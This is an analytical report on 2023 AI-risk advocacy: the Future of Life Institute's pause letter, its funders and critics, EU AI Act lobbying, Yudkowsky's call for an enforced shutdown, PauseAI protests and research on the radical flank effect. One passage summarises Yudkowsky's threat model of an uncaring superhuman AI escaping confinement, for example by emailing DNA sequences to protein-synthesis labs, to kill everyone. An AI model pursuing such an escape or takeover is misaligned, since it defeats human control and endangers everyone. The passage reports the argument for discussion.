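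Schwartz (2023) reported that one of the FTX estate's lawsuits quoted a memo between Bankman-Fried's brother Gabriel and an officer of the FTX Foundation about buying an island nation and building a bunker there. The bunker was meant to "ensure that most EAs survive" an event that killed at least half of humanity. The memo has no bearing on whether Hinton or Bengio had good reasons for signing a statement in May 2023.

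The movement prided itself on careful reasoning about risk, yet it had accepted and publicly celebrated a donor whose company was defrauding its customers. It is reasonable to trust its leaders' judgement a little less after that, particularly when they vouch for people. But FTX also fooled professional investors, and failing to spot the fraud is poor evidence about what a recipient believes or whether its warnings are sincere.

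Organizations had an obvious motive to distance themselves from effective altruism. The Future of Life Institute says in its *Frequently asked questions* that it is not an effective altruist organization. As a description of its formal status, that is consistent with the $1.9 million it took from Open Philanthropy, a tiny fraction of what Buterin gave. But the answer leaves out how closely the institute's circle and the movement overlap. Grants also went in both directions. Kindora lists a payment of $161,865 from the institute to Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, for a machine learning fellowship program.

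The institute had been putting eminent signatories at the front of its letters since 2015. At least in the institute's case, this chronology gives little support to the idea that the 2023 statements featured famous scientists in response to the FTX scandal, as a way to separate the cause from the movement.

### Why the donors paid, and what critics feared

The donors said they gave because they thought the danger was real and too few people were working on it. When Open Philanthropy gave the institute $100,000, it wrote in *Future of Life Institute — General Support* that it had been "impressed with FLI’s past work" and hoped for more opportunities of the same kind, but had "some reservations" about the institute's plans. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, told Politico that the idea that it or its grantees were in this for the money was "misguided". He added that it also funded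 many AI policy groups that "don’t particularly share our concerns around catastrophic risks".

Tallinn gave a more specific account on a November 2023 podcast, which Bordelon quotes. He said he had spent about a decade funding safety research that amounted to "AI companies' homework". He had now concluded that the research would not be ready in time, and would put his money into regulation and perhaps lobbyists. His worry about AI stayed the same while his spending moved toward politics, so in his case the worry seems to have guided the spending.

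Critics worried more about the donors' influence than their sincerity. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute who doubts that AI threatens human existence, told Bordelon she worried about "how much influence these people have" over officials who do not understand the technology well. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that the focus on cataclysm was "speculative science fiction." Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that this focus would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and the loss of privacy. On this view, donors can have influence without dictating what anyone writes, by paying for full-time advocates for one set of concerns while others depend on academics' spare time.

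Cumming replied that the institute's efforts "pale in comparison" with what large technology companies spend against regulation. The $180,000 the institute spent lobbying Congress in 2023 supports that reply to the charge that it dominated lobbying, but the reply answers Mitchell less well, because much of the institute's influence comes through other groups. Kindora's list of its grants includes money for Tarbell, which supports journalists who cover AI, and for advocacy on the EU's AI Act. The list also includes research on nuclear war and biodiversity conservation, so not all of the institute's grants went to raising alarm about AI.

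The Center for AI Safety is a better example of the critics' point. Both of its large known donors came to AI risk through effective altruism and held similar views about which dangers mattered most. Having two donors protected the center when one went bankrupt, but it did not show that funders with different outlooks had independently judged the work worth funding. Signatures on the extinction statement from scientists who took no money from either donor are therefore better evidence than the center's budget that concern about AI extended beyond the movement.

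## The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute put the pause letter together quickly. The letter is dated 22 March, but the institute published it on Tuesday 28 March, two weeks after the release of GPT-4, according to *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023), which objected to the letter. The institute reused much of the method of its earlier campaigns, including approaching experts privately and having famous people sign first, but this time it lost control of the list of names.

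### Drafting, embargo and false names

The institute's staff had consulted Bengio, Russell and the heads of several nonprofits on the text. Tegmark said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that Musk had no role in drafting it. In the same week, another nonprofit, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) mentions this request as a sign of wider momentum. It does not name the nonprofits the institute consulted, so readers cannot tell whether the letter and the request were connected.

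The institute then personally approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry, "weeks before the letter was published", according to *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023). The signatories can hardly have seen the published version more than two weeks ahead, because it mentions GPT-4.

Journalists received the letter under embargo, but someone shared it on social media early, and strangers began adding false names. Gorrell, in *“Ja Rule” “Signed” The AI Open Letter Today*, found Sam Altman and Bill Gates at the top of the list. If Altman had signed, he would have been asking his own company to stop. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, replied that both signatures were fake and that the institute had removed them and tightened its checks. Altman's name reappeared after the embargo ended, and the rapper Ja Rule's name also appeared. Vice's *The Open Letter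 to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported false entries for Yann LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Hendrix (2023), in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems*, noted an entry for the film character John Wick, with his occupation given as massage therapist.

The institute kept collecting signatures but stopped displaying new ones until its staff caught up on verification. It said it had directly verified the names near the top. Several people working in AI had already told Gorrell privately that they "didn't trust any of it". Their distrust was reasonable for the long list but not for the leading names, since a Reuters reporter confirmed Musk's and Mostaque's signatures and Bengio defended the letter at a press conference on 29 March. The institute had been verifying signatures since 2015 and should have expected impostors. Its mistakes look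 more like the result of haste than of careful orchestration, although a coordinated campaign could also have made them.

### What the signature totals count

Published counts of the letter's signatories range from about 1,100 to more than 50,000, mainly because some count the names on display and others seem to count everyone who filled in the form. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) gave the number at launch. Vice reported more than 30,000 signatories within days, when the public list was still a small fraction of that. By mid-April the institute claimed over 20,000, and TNW reported over 26,000 later that month.

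| Total | Date | Source | What it probably counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,100 | 29 March 2023 | Kahn | Names on display |
| Over 1,800 | 31 March 2023 | Reuters | Names on display |
| Over 30,000 | Late March 2023 | Vice | Everyone who had filled in the form |
| Over 26,000 | April 2023 | TNW | Names the institute had accepted |
| Over 50,000 | May 2023 | Struckman and Kupiec | Everyone who had filled in the form |
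| 31,810 | 2026 | Future of Life Institute | Names the institute had accepted |

The institute's counter has also shown 33,705. The institute invites people to report signatures added in error, so later removals could explain the difference. In its FAQs, dated 31 March, it claims more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors as signatories, although Reuters counted only about 1,800 signatures in total that day. The institute may have included people it had not yet checked, or added the figures later, since it kept updating the FAQs.

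### Why people signed

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec wrote their study for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Tegmark teaches. They emailed the first hundred signatories who had public addresses, and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, a response rate of about 26%. They interviewed 21 people, and others answered through online forms. The interviewees lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

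Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and some thought it was the wrong step. Most did not agree with the letter's apocalyptic scenario. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, said that people weigh up a document like this without agreeing with all of it, and that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

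They signed the letter to get attention. Some hoped to give companies an excuse to be careful, because a firm that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. Others hoped to influence governments. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market.

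They worried mostly about present or near-future problems, including misinformation, people's attachment to chatbots, fraud, job losses and the growing power of a few companies. Winfield was angry about the low pay and lack of psychological support for online content moderators. A few feared extinction. James Koppel, a software specialist, argued that nobody should build systems more powerful than GPT-4 if there was even a 1% chance that AI would wipe out humanity.

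The study is the best evidence on what the signatories thought, but it is limited. The 106 people who did not reply might have answered differently, and MIT was overrepresented in the sample. One interviewee, the former Microsoft executive Yu-Ting Kuo, had not signed the letter. Struckman and Kupiec say "almost none" and "a large majority" without giving counts. They let interviewees approve how the paper represented them, which protects against misquotation but also lets people make their reasons sound better. Most of the interviews took place in late April and May, after weeks of criticism, when signatories might have wanted to sound more detached than in March. The early, personally invited signatories may also differ from the thousands who signed later.

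Even so, every signatory who took part agreed that AI development was moving too fast, and none would have left it entirely to the market. A signature on the pause letter is fair evidence of that view, but poor evidence that the signatory expected human extinction or even wanted this particular pause. Newspapers that counted Vardi as a supporter of the letter were right, but his signature did not mean that he endorsed its most frightening passages. The fact that so many signatories rejected parts of the letter also weakens the idea that they were repeating a script.

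The best-known signatories had doubts too. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, said the letter "isn't perfect, but the spirit is right". Mostaque tweeted that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea. Two weeks after the letter, the institute published a policy paper that quoted him as saying it was time to "take a pause for the good of everyone".

The organizers also did not expect to get what they asked for. In its March FAQs, the institute said its "central hope" was a pause in which the companies would coordinate on safety. But six months later, in Albergotti (2023), *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, Tegmark said he had never expected an immediate pause. His main goal was to make people feel safe discussing a slowdown without being taken for "Luddite scaremongers". Fortune (2023) reported that Musk had told a conference in June that he "didn’t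 think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but wanted to put his view on record. Campaigners often ask for more than they expect to get, and Tegmark may well have wanted a pause he thought unlikely. But the institute had given people good reason to read the letter as a practical proposal, which was not its main purpose.

### The researchers who objected

The letter opens with the claim that systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". A footnote lists 12 works in support. The first is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell about the harms of large language models. Bender objected that these harms came from concentrated power, systems of oppression, and damage to the information ecosystem and the natural environment, and had "never been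 about 'too powerful AI'".

Tegmark replied that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter. This does not justify citing Bender, who rejected the sentence her work was cited to support, though the rule is reasonable in general. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work the institute had also cited, made a similar complaint. Her research was about how present-day AI could worsen threats such as climate change and nuclear war, and she told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to do so. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, another cited researcher, stood by the letter.

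Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the 2021 paper, explained their objections more fully in their joint statement. They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media. But they accused the institute of longtermism, a philosophy that gives great moral weight to the far future, and said the letter addressed "none of the ongoing harms" from AI. They wanted laws that would force companies to document their training data and answer for what their products do. They also wanted the people most affected, including gig workers, migrants and artists, to have a say.

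The claim that the letter addressed "none" of the existing harms was too strong. The letter asks whether we should let machines flood the public with propaganda, a question Bender herself welcomed, and it objects to leaving decisions to "unelected tech leaders". But it does not mention discrimination, exploited workers or the use of people's writing and art without permission. The institute listed discrimination and effects on labor among its concerns in the FAQs, three days after the letter was published. By then the argument had become one between present and future harms, although Winfield, who had signed the letter, and Gebru, who attacked it, were angry about the same treatment of workers.

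### Hype, Musk and the pause itself

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that the letter would help the companies it criticized. In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI Snake Oil, they called it "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates the power of its target. They argued that if the public believed language models were almost uncontrollably powerful, the companies would look like geniuses and have an excuse to keep their models secret. Kapoor and Narayanan thought the real danger was that people would trust mediocre tools. They pointed to the news site CNET, which had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them. They also doubted that anyone could contain the technology, since a compressed language model already ran on a 2020 laptop. They favored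 regulating AI through product safety and consumer protection.

The institute answered that no law of nature prevents AI from matching people at most tasks, and that the leading companies say they are trying to build such systems. It admitted that it might be wrong about the timing. Its view of AI capabilities has held up better than Kapoor and Narayanan's, because AI systems have advanced far beyond GPT-4. Their warning about careless use and their point about secrecy did not depend on slow progress. But their claim that the letter served the companies is hard to reconcile with its call for a government-imposed halt to those companies' most important work, outside audits, and liability for harm.

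Some also suspected Musk of trying to slow a competitor. He had co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and since become a critic of the company, and a pause would have held back its next model. Tegmark called the idea "quite hilarious". Reuters first called the Musk Foundation the institute's primary donor, then corrected this to "a major" one. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development is*, the foundation gave €3,531,696 in 2021 and was the institute's largest listed donor, though Buterin gave far more that year. Musk may have had a commercial motive for signing, but that would not explain why Bengio or Russell helped with the text.

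Other critics focused on the pause. Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, called it "a terrible idea". He said only governments could enforce it, and thought that having them halt technologies they did not understand would set a bad precedent. Mitchell pointed out that nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute suggested measuring power by the amount of computation used to train a model, which most researchers treated as a rough guide. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the White House's AI blueprint, liked the idea of a pause but wanted it to cover systems already in use. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little.

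These disagreements make a missing signature hard to interpret. One researcher who had spent five or six years studying how to interpret language models told Murray that his main reason for not signing was that the letter lacked "concrete, real dangers and actionable plans". Like Bender and Yudkowsky, he was worried about AI. Neither his absence from the list nor Vardi's presence on it shows how dangerous each man thought AI was.

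### The institute's work on policy

The institute had been trying to change European law for at least ten months before the letter. The EU's AI Act, then still a draft, sorted AI systems by what people used them for, which left it unclear how to treat a model with many uses. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) recommended adding articles to the Act for such models. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI in* (2022) records that the institute published a letter in October 2022 with ten civil society groups, including the digital rights organizations EDRi and Access Now. They wanted developers and the businesses that use their models to share responsibility for complying with the Act.

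Large technology companies were lobbying for the opposite. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) describes an "intense push by Big Tech" to place the duties on those businesses alone. In late 2022 the EU's member governments proposed extending some requirements to general-purpose AI but postponed the hardest questions. The institute was therefore opposing the leading AI companies on this issue before it wrote the pause letter, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was acting on their behalf.

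Musk's support may also have caused problems for the institute in Brussels. NEWS.am, summarizing a report on the institute's lobbying after he bought Twitter, suggested that his contradictions might make lawmakers nervous about talking to the institute.

The pause letter gave the institute an opening to press for detailed measures. On 12 April it published the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), with seven recommendations:

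- mandatory audits and certification by independent third parties
- control of access to large amounts of computing power, which companies would get only after a risk assessment
- national AI agencies
- liability for harm, including strict liability (which requires no proof of fault) for developers of general-purpose AI
- watermarks in AI models, to help trace leaks
- more public money for safety research
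- standards for identifying AI-generated content and for disclosing conflicts of interest in AI recommendations

The institute also proposed designing chips that could alert regulators to unauthorized training runs. It was more specific about present harms than the letter had been, discussing biased credit scoring and a wrongful arrest caused by facial recognition. It conceded that governments might not manage all this in six months.

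Later in April, 12 members of the European Parliament (2023) from five political groups replied in an open letter. They included Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, who were leading the Parliament's work on the AI Act. They disagreed with some of the institute's "more alarmist statements" but endorsed its "core message", the need for "significant political attention". They promised rules for foundation models, the large models on which developers build other products, and asked von der Leyen and President Joe Biden to convene a global summit.

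That version of the core message no longer included the pause. In securitization terms, this audience accepted that the subject was urgent but rejected the exceptional measure and returned to ordinary lawmaking. That was a partial success for the institute, because it had been seeking rules for general-purpose models in Brussels since 2022.

Some of the pause letter's fiercest critics disagreed with its supporters about which dangers mattered most but asked European lawmakers for much the same thing. Gebru helped lead a policy brief against exempting general-purpose AI from the AI Act, which the AI Now Institute published with more than 50 other signatories.

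As negotiations on the Act entered their final stage in July, the institute used the scientists' warnings to argue for a strong law. *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) cited them on its first page. It also argued that investment in computing power, data and talent would decide where the industry grew, in reply to lawmakers who feared that regulation would drive AI out of Europe.

The letter's effect is hard to establish. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023), the Future of Life Institute claimed that it had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk" and cited a stronger European draft law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have drawn politicians' attention anyway, and the European Parliament had been debating general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022. The parliamentarians'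 reply is better evidence because they named the letter, though they gave the speed of recent progress as their reason for reconsidering the law. In the same review, Marcus saw "photo opportunities, but not enough action" and noted that no new laws had passed.

The companies never paused. On 30 May, the Future of Life Institute (2023) complained that there had been no hint of "even a slowdown" and that competition had intensified. By the letter's first anniversary, the institute no longer expected the companies to restrain themselves and had concluded that safety "will have to be imposed from the outside" (Future of Life Institute, 2024).

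## The shutdown demand, the PauseAI protests and the radical flank effect

In TIME on 29 March 2023, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the pause letter asked for too little. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to the training of large AI systems and said governments should be ready to enforce it by bombing data centers. By May a new group called PauseAI was holding small street protests. Some people who worked on AI risk hoped the shutdown demand and the protests would make the pause letter look moderate, while others feared the public would dismiss everyone in the field as a fringe.

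### Why Yudkowsky wanted more than a pause

Yudkowsky belonged to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing and that he respected the people who had signed the letter calling for it. But the letter was about "human-competitive" systems, and he thought the real danger would come from systems smarter than people. In his view, nobody could calculate when that would happen, and a company might build such a system without noticing.

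Yudkowsky argued that engineers do not know how to make an AI care about people, and that an AI that didn't care would use the world's resources, including human bodies, for its own ends. He thought people could not stop it, because it would think far faster than they do and would not stay confined to computers. It could, for example, email DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order. He concluded that the most likely result of building such a system under anything like current conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

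He also thought six months was far too short. AI research had taken more than 60 years to reach its current state, and he guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. Engineers usually learn from failures, but he expected the first failure with a superhuman system to kill everyone.

Someone who accepts only that engineers cannot yet control an AI's goals has a good reason to support a pause. Yudkowsky's near-certainty of extinction also requires that those goals would be incompatible with human life and that nobody could stop the AI.

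### What he asked governments to do

The article called for governments to shut down all large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and to track every GPU sold. Governments would also cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as training methods became more efficient. Militaries would not be exempt. Yudkowsky considered an exception for systems trained only for biology, but would have dropped it if it complicated matters.

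The ban would also cover countries that had not agreed to it. Under the proposal, if one of them was building a large computing cluster, the countries that had agreed should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and accept some risk of nuclear war. VICE covered the proposal under the headline "AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI."

In notes on 30 and 31 March, Yudkowsky denied proposing nuclear strikes. He said he meant that a threat of nuclear retaliation should not deter a conventional attack on a data center. He admitted that attacking a country outside the treaty would be extraordinary, but pointed to Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor. He distinguished lawful force by governments from violence by individuals, which he did not endorse. He did not expect any government to adopt his plan.

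Effective altruists argued over the plan in a forum discussion of Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, the version of the article posted there. One commenter added the example of Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected Syrian nuclear site and noted that neither attack had led to war. Another replied that the examples were a poor guide to bombing a data center in a nuclear-armed country, because Israel had nuclear weapons and its targets did not. A third thought the plan made sense for someone who put the chance of catastrophe above 99%, but was "absolutely insane" for someone who put it below 20%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how likely extinction was, and only partly about whether governments should ever use force against a technology.

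The article was a more complete securitizing move than the pause letter. Yudkowsky stated the threat to humanity without hedging and asked for exceptional measures, including war. But he could not carry out any of them himself, so his plan depended on persuading governments.

### The question at the White House

The article came up at a White House press briefing the day after it appeared. Peter Doocy of Fox News first asked whether the administration would regulate AI as the pause letter's signatories wanted. Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre replied that the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights already addressed a number of the challenges in the letter and that a "comprehensive process" was under way, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023).

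Doocy then quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone would die and asked whether she agreed that it "does not sound good". Jean-Pierre and others in the room laughed. When Doocy said it sounded crazy and asked whether it was, she referred again to the comprehensive process and said the White House had seen the letter and understood the concerns. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* reported the exchange.

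Yudkowsky's prediction reached the White House within a day, a success for someone trying to make the idea acceptable to discuss. Jean-Pierre did not accept or reject it. She treated AI as a matter for ordinary policymaking, as the European parliamentarians who answered the pause letter did in April.

### PauseAI's first protests

Joep Meindertsma, a 31-year-old Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in the spring of 2023 and named it after the pause letter. He had begun to worry about AI after hearing a talk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and he put his job as a chief executive on hold to campaign full-time. *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels* (Volpicelli, 2023) described a protest on 23 May outside Microsoft's lobbying office. Five people came, one with a placard that read "10 percent extinction risk is not acceptable".

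PauseAI had about 140 members on Discord. Meindertsma said most worked in technology or had a background in AI safety. One of the five in Brussels worked for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch foundation concerned with threats to human survival. PauseAI had also protested near Google DeepMind's headquarters in London and outside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco.

PauseAI (2023) chose Microsoft as the target of its Brussels protest because the company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. In its call for the protest, the group asked governments to hold a summit on the risks of AI and to pause development until they were "sufficiently prepared". It also wanted an international treaty. These demands went further than the six-month pause, but did not include airstrikes, as Yudkowsky's had.

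The parliamentarians working on the EU's AI Act had already called for a summit in April, so PauseAI deserves little credit for the one that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November. The group protested outside. Meindertsma called the declaration that governments signed at the summit a small first step and said the world needed binding treaties.

The protests got a lot of press for their size. *Go Mobilize*, a comparison with the earlier campaigns against genetically modified food, found "outsized media coverage" for AI protests generally, but also that the protesters lacked political allies because few policymakers saw AI as a threat to human existence. In Brussels, Meindertsma had arranged to meet a European Commission official on the day of the protest, but the meeting was postponed.

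### Did funders stay away to protect their access?

PauseAI told Volpicelli that it had no sponsors or interest groups behind it. It later warned supporters that it had only enough money for about six more months. Some supporters suspected that the large funders of AI safety avoided protest groups to stay on good terms with officials and AI companies.

The suspicion is consistent with how the movement had operated. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes it as having worked mostly behind the scenes, playing an "inside game". Some members worried about offending the companies. In the forum discussion *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, one critic complained that protesters had chanted "Demis Hassabis, reckless" and doubted that such scenes would build the "necessary" bridges.

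But a funder could have turned PauseAI down for reasons other than protecting its access. In *tlevin's Shortform*, a writer on AI policy argued that radical proposals can also make allies look unreasonable, and that the more effective people in Washington look for small wins. A funder who agreed would have avoided PauseAI even if it had no access to protect. PauseAI was also about a month old in May 2023, which is enough to explain why it had no large grants then. The access explanation is plausible, but these arguments come from forum users and journalists and do not show why any particular funder turned PauseAI down.

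Organizations with their own money had more freedom. The Future of Life Institute had called for a halt to the leading companies' main work, and because of Buterin's gift, it did not need approval from those companies or from Open Philanthropy.

### The radical flank effect

In sociology, the radical flank effect is the change that a movement's radicals cause in support for its moderates. Herbert Haines introduced the idea in a 1984 study of fundraising by American civil rights organizations in the 1960s. Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate organizations* reports that Haines found white donors gave more to moderate organizations such as the NAACP as radical Black organizations became more prominent. Many people had expected a white backlash that would also hurt the moderates.

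Psychologists have an explanation for each outcome. In a contrast effect, people compare the moderates with the radicals and find the moderates more reasonable. In an assimilation effect, people see both as one movement, and their dislike of the radicals spreads to the moderates.

Historical studies like Haines's can't easily show cause and effect, because radicals may turn to extreme tactics when moderates are already winning public support. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) addressed this problem in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* by running two online experiments with 2,772 people in total.

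Each participant read about two campaign groups. The description of the first came in one of four versions, which combined moderate or radical aims with moderate or radical tactics. In the animal rights experiment, the radical aim was to end all human use of animals for food, and the radical tactics included blocking traffic, dousing meat trucks with blood and entrails and, in some cases, advocating violence against farmers. In the climate experiment, the radical aim was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, and the radical tactics included damaging property and throwing stones at employees' cars. All participants then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated their support for it.

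| First group's aims and tactics | Support for the moderate group: animal rights | Support for the moderate group: climate |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate aims, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate aims, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical aims, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical aims, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

In both experiments, which used different scales, radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by about a seventh of a standard deviation, a small effect. Radical aims had no reliable effect on that support in either experiment. Radical tactics and radical aims both reduced support for the radical group itself.

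Simpson and colleagues warned that their design favored contrast, because participants read about the two groups one right after the other. Participants also knew that the groups were separate. Outside an experiment, opponents can try to persuade the public that moderates and radicals are the same people, which could reduce the benefit to the moderates or even harm them.

### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

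Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, tested for the radical flank effect in a real campaign. In November 2022, activists from Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. The polling company YouGov surveyed a representative sample of British adults just before the protests and again afterwards, and 1,415 people answered both times. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. It tended to rise more among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown.

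The survey is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment because it had no comparison group that missed the protests. The UN climate conference COP27, held at the same time, could also have influenced the results. Social Change Lab pointed out that greater awareness of Just Stop Oil went with more support for Friends of the Earth but not for climate policies, which would be odd if the conference were the only cause. Still, people who followed the news more closely that fortnight could have heard more about both groups. The survey also asked about the two groups together, which may have exaggerated the difference between them.

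*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) appeared in *Nature Sustainability*. Brent Simpson also led the 2022 experiments, so the teams behind the two main results overlap.

Later experiments had mixed results. Faunalytics' *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support* describes one in which 485 people in Britain read a fake newspaper article about a protest against a fictional university. In that experiment, a radical flank raised support for the moderates, but in a second study it lowered support for the radicals instead. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports that extreme protests reduced support for the activists but left people more concerned about climate change and more willing to act.

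The last finding may matter more to campaigners than the reputation of any one group. But the British survey found no increase in support for climate policies from awareness of Just Stop Oil, and it found slight evidence, too weak to rely on, that people who already had little sympathy for the cause became less sympathetic.

### Did the shutdown demand help or hurt in 2023?

Yudkowsky's demand was radical, but he made it in a magazine article, and PauseAI's protests were small and peaceful. The closest match in the 2022 experiments is therefore the group with radical aims and moderate tactics, which did not reliably help or hurt the moderates. But readers who took his reference to airstrikes as a call for violence might have reacted as participants did to radical tactics.

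The pause letter was better placed to benefit from a radical flank effect than the extinction statement. Yudkowsky's article appeared within a day of the letter and criticized it for asking too little, so readers could easily compare the two. *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023), an April column in BusinessWorld, compared them and said that his proposal "goes much further". The extinction statement came two months after the letter and proposed no measure that could look mild beside his.

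Officials' reactions show little sign of either effect. Jean-Pierre gave her respectful answer about the letter before Doocy brought up Yudkowsky, so Doocy cannot have prompted it by comparing the two. Her second answer was also about the letter, which suggests that she did not distinguish very sharply between it and Yudkowsky's article. Three weeks after the article, the European parliamentarians still found some of the institute's own statements alarmist, so if Yudkowsky had made the letter look moderate, the effect on them was limited. But they also endorsed the letter's core message, so he had not discredited it either.

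In the forum discussion of Yudkowsky's article, one commenter expected that "we lose credibility" and that people would become harder to work with. Another commenter showed the article to four friends outside the movement. One said it made sense to slow AI down drastically, and another supported safeguards but found the article overwrought. Four friends are too few to show whether the article hurt the movement's credibility, but the second reaction shows that people can dislike how someone argues and still accept part of the conclusion.

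The evidence on AI protests has not improved much. In *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy*, one participant worried that many people would first hear of the risk from "those crazy fringe protestors". Another called that a strong conclusion with no evidence, and was asked for evidence of the opposite. The experiments on animal rights and climate are the best guide, but most people already had views on those subjects. In 2023, many people were hearing about the risk of extinction from AI for the first time, and may not have known that the movement had moderates.

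Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, thinks that the range of acceptable opinion has shifted a great deal. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, she cites the former senator Mitt Romney, who called extinction risk from AI "our highest and most urgent national priority". Elmore has an interest in showing that campaigning works, and AI became far more capable over the same three years, which would have worried people even without protests. The law has changed more slowly. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* notes that Britain's AI bill has stalled and that the EU has delayed and slimmed down parts of the AI Act.

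Moderates can also affect radicals. *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect* illustrates this with a story about treasure hunters in a collapsing cave. The moderates promise to manage the danger, so when a large rock falls, the group puts on helmets instead of leaving. If the analogy holds for AI, mild proposals could make a full halt harder to achieve. Yudkowsky objected to the pause letter for a similar reason, although he thought a six-month pause was better than none.

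### Later groups, and violence

PauseAI has grown but is still small. PauseAI (2026) reported that more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta on 28 February 2026, and called the march the largest protest ever focused on AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimated 300 at the peak. PauseAI organized the march with Pull the Plug and other groups. The organizers wanted the heads of AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause.

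Members of Stop AI, founded in California in 2024, have blocked the entrances to OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested some of them. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* describes the blockades as a way to show worried members of the public that they too can act. It cites a poll in which 63% of Americans wanted regulators to prevent superintelligent AI, but concedes that most probably do not feel strongly about it yet. Blockades are much closer to Just Stop Oil's methods than anything PauseAI did in 2023, so a positive radical flank effect has been more likely since Stop AI began.

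In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over fears that one of Stop AI's founders might attack them, but no attack followed. Stop AI had already expelled him after another leader accused him of assault, and the group itself alerted OpenAI and the police.

In April 2026 someone attacked Sam Altman's home. The suspect also went to OpenAI's headquarters, where he tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the violence and said he had never been a member. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reported that he had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years. These posts are a weak connection and do not show that PauseAI encouraged him.

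Transformer raised the harder problem that a person who is certain AI will kill everyone may come to see violence as the lesser evil. Yudkowsky had tried to rule out that inference in March 2023 by distinguishing lawful from unlawful force, and had warned that describing his treaty as "violence" might encourage terrorism. His distinction gives a clear reason to reject such attacks, but it can restrain only people who accept it.

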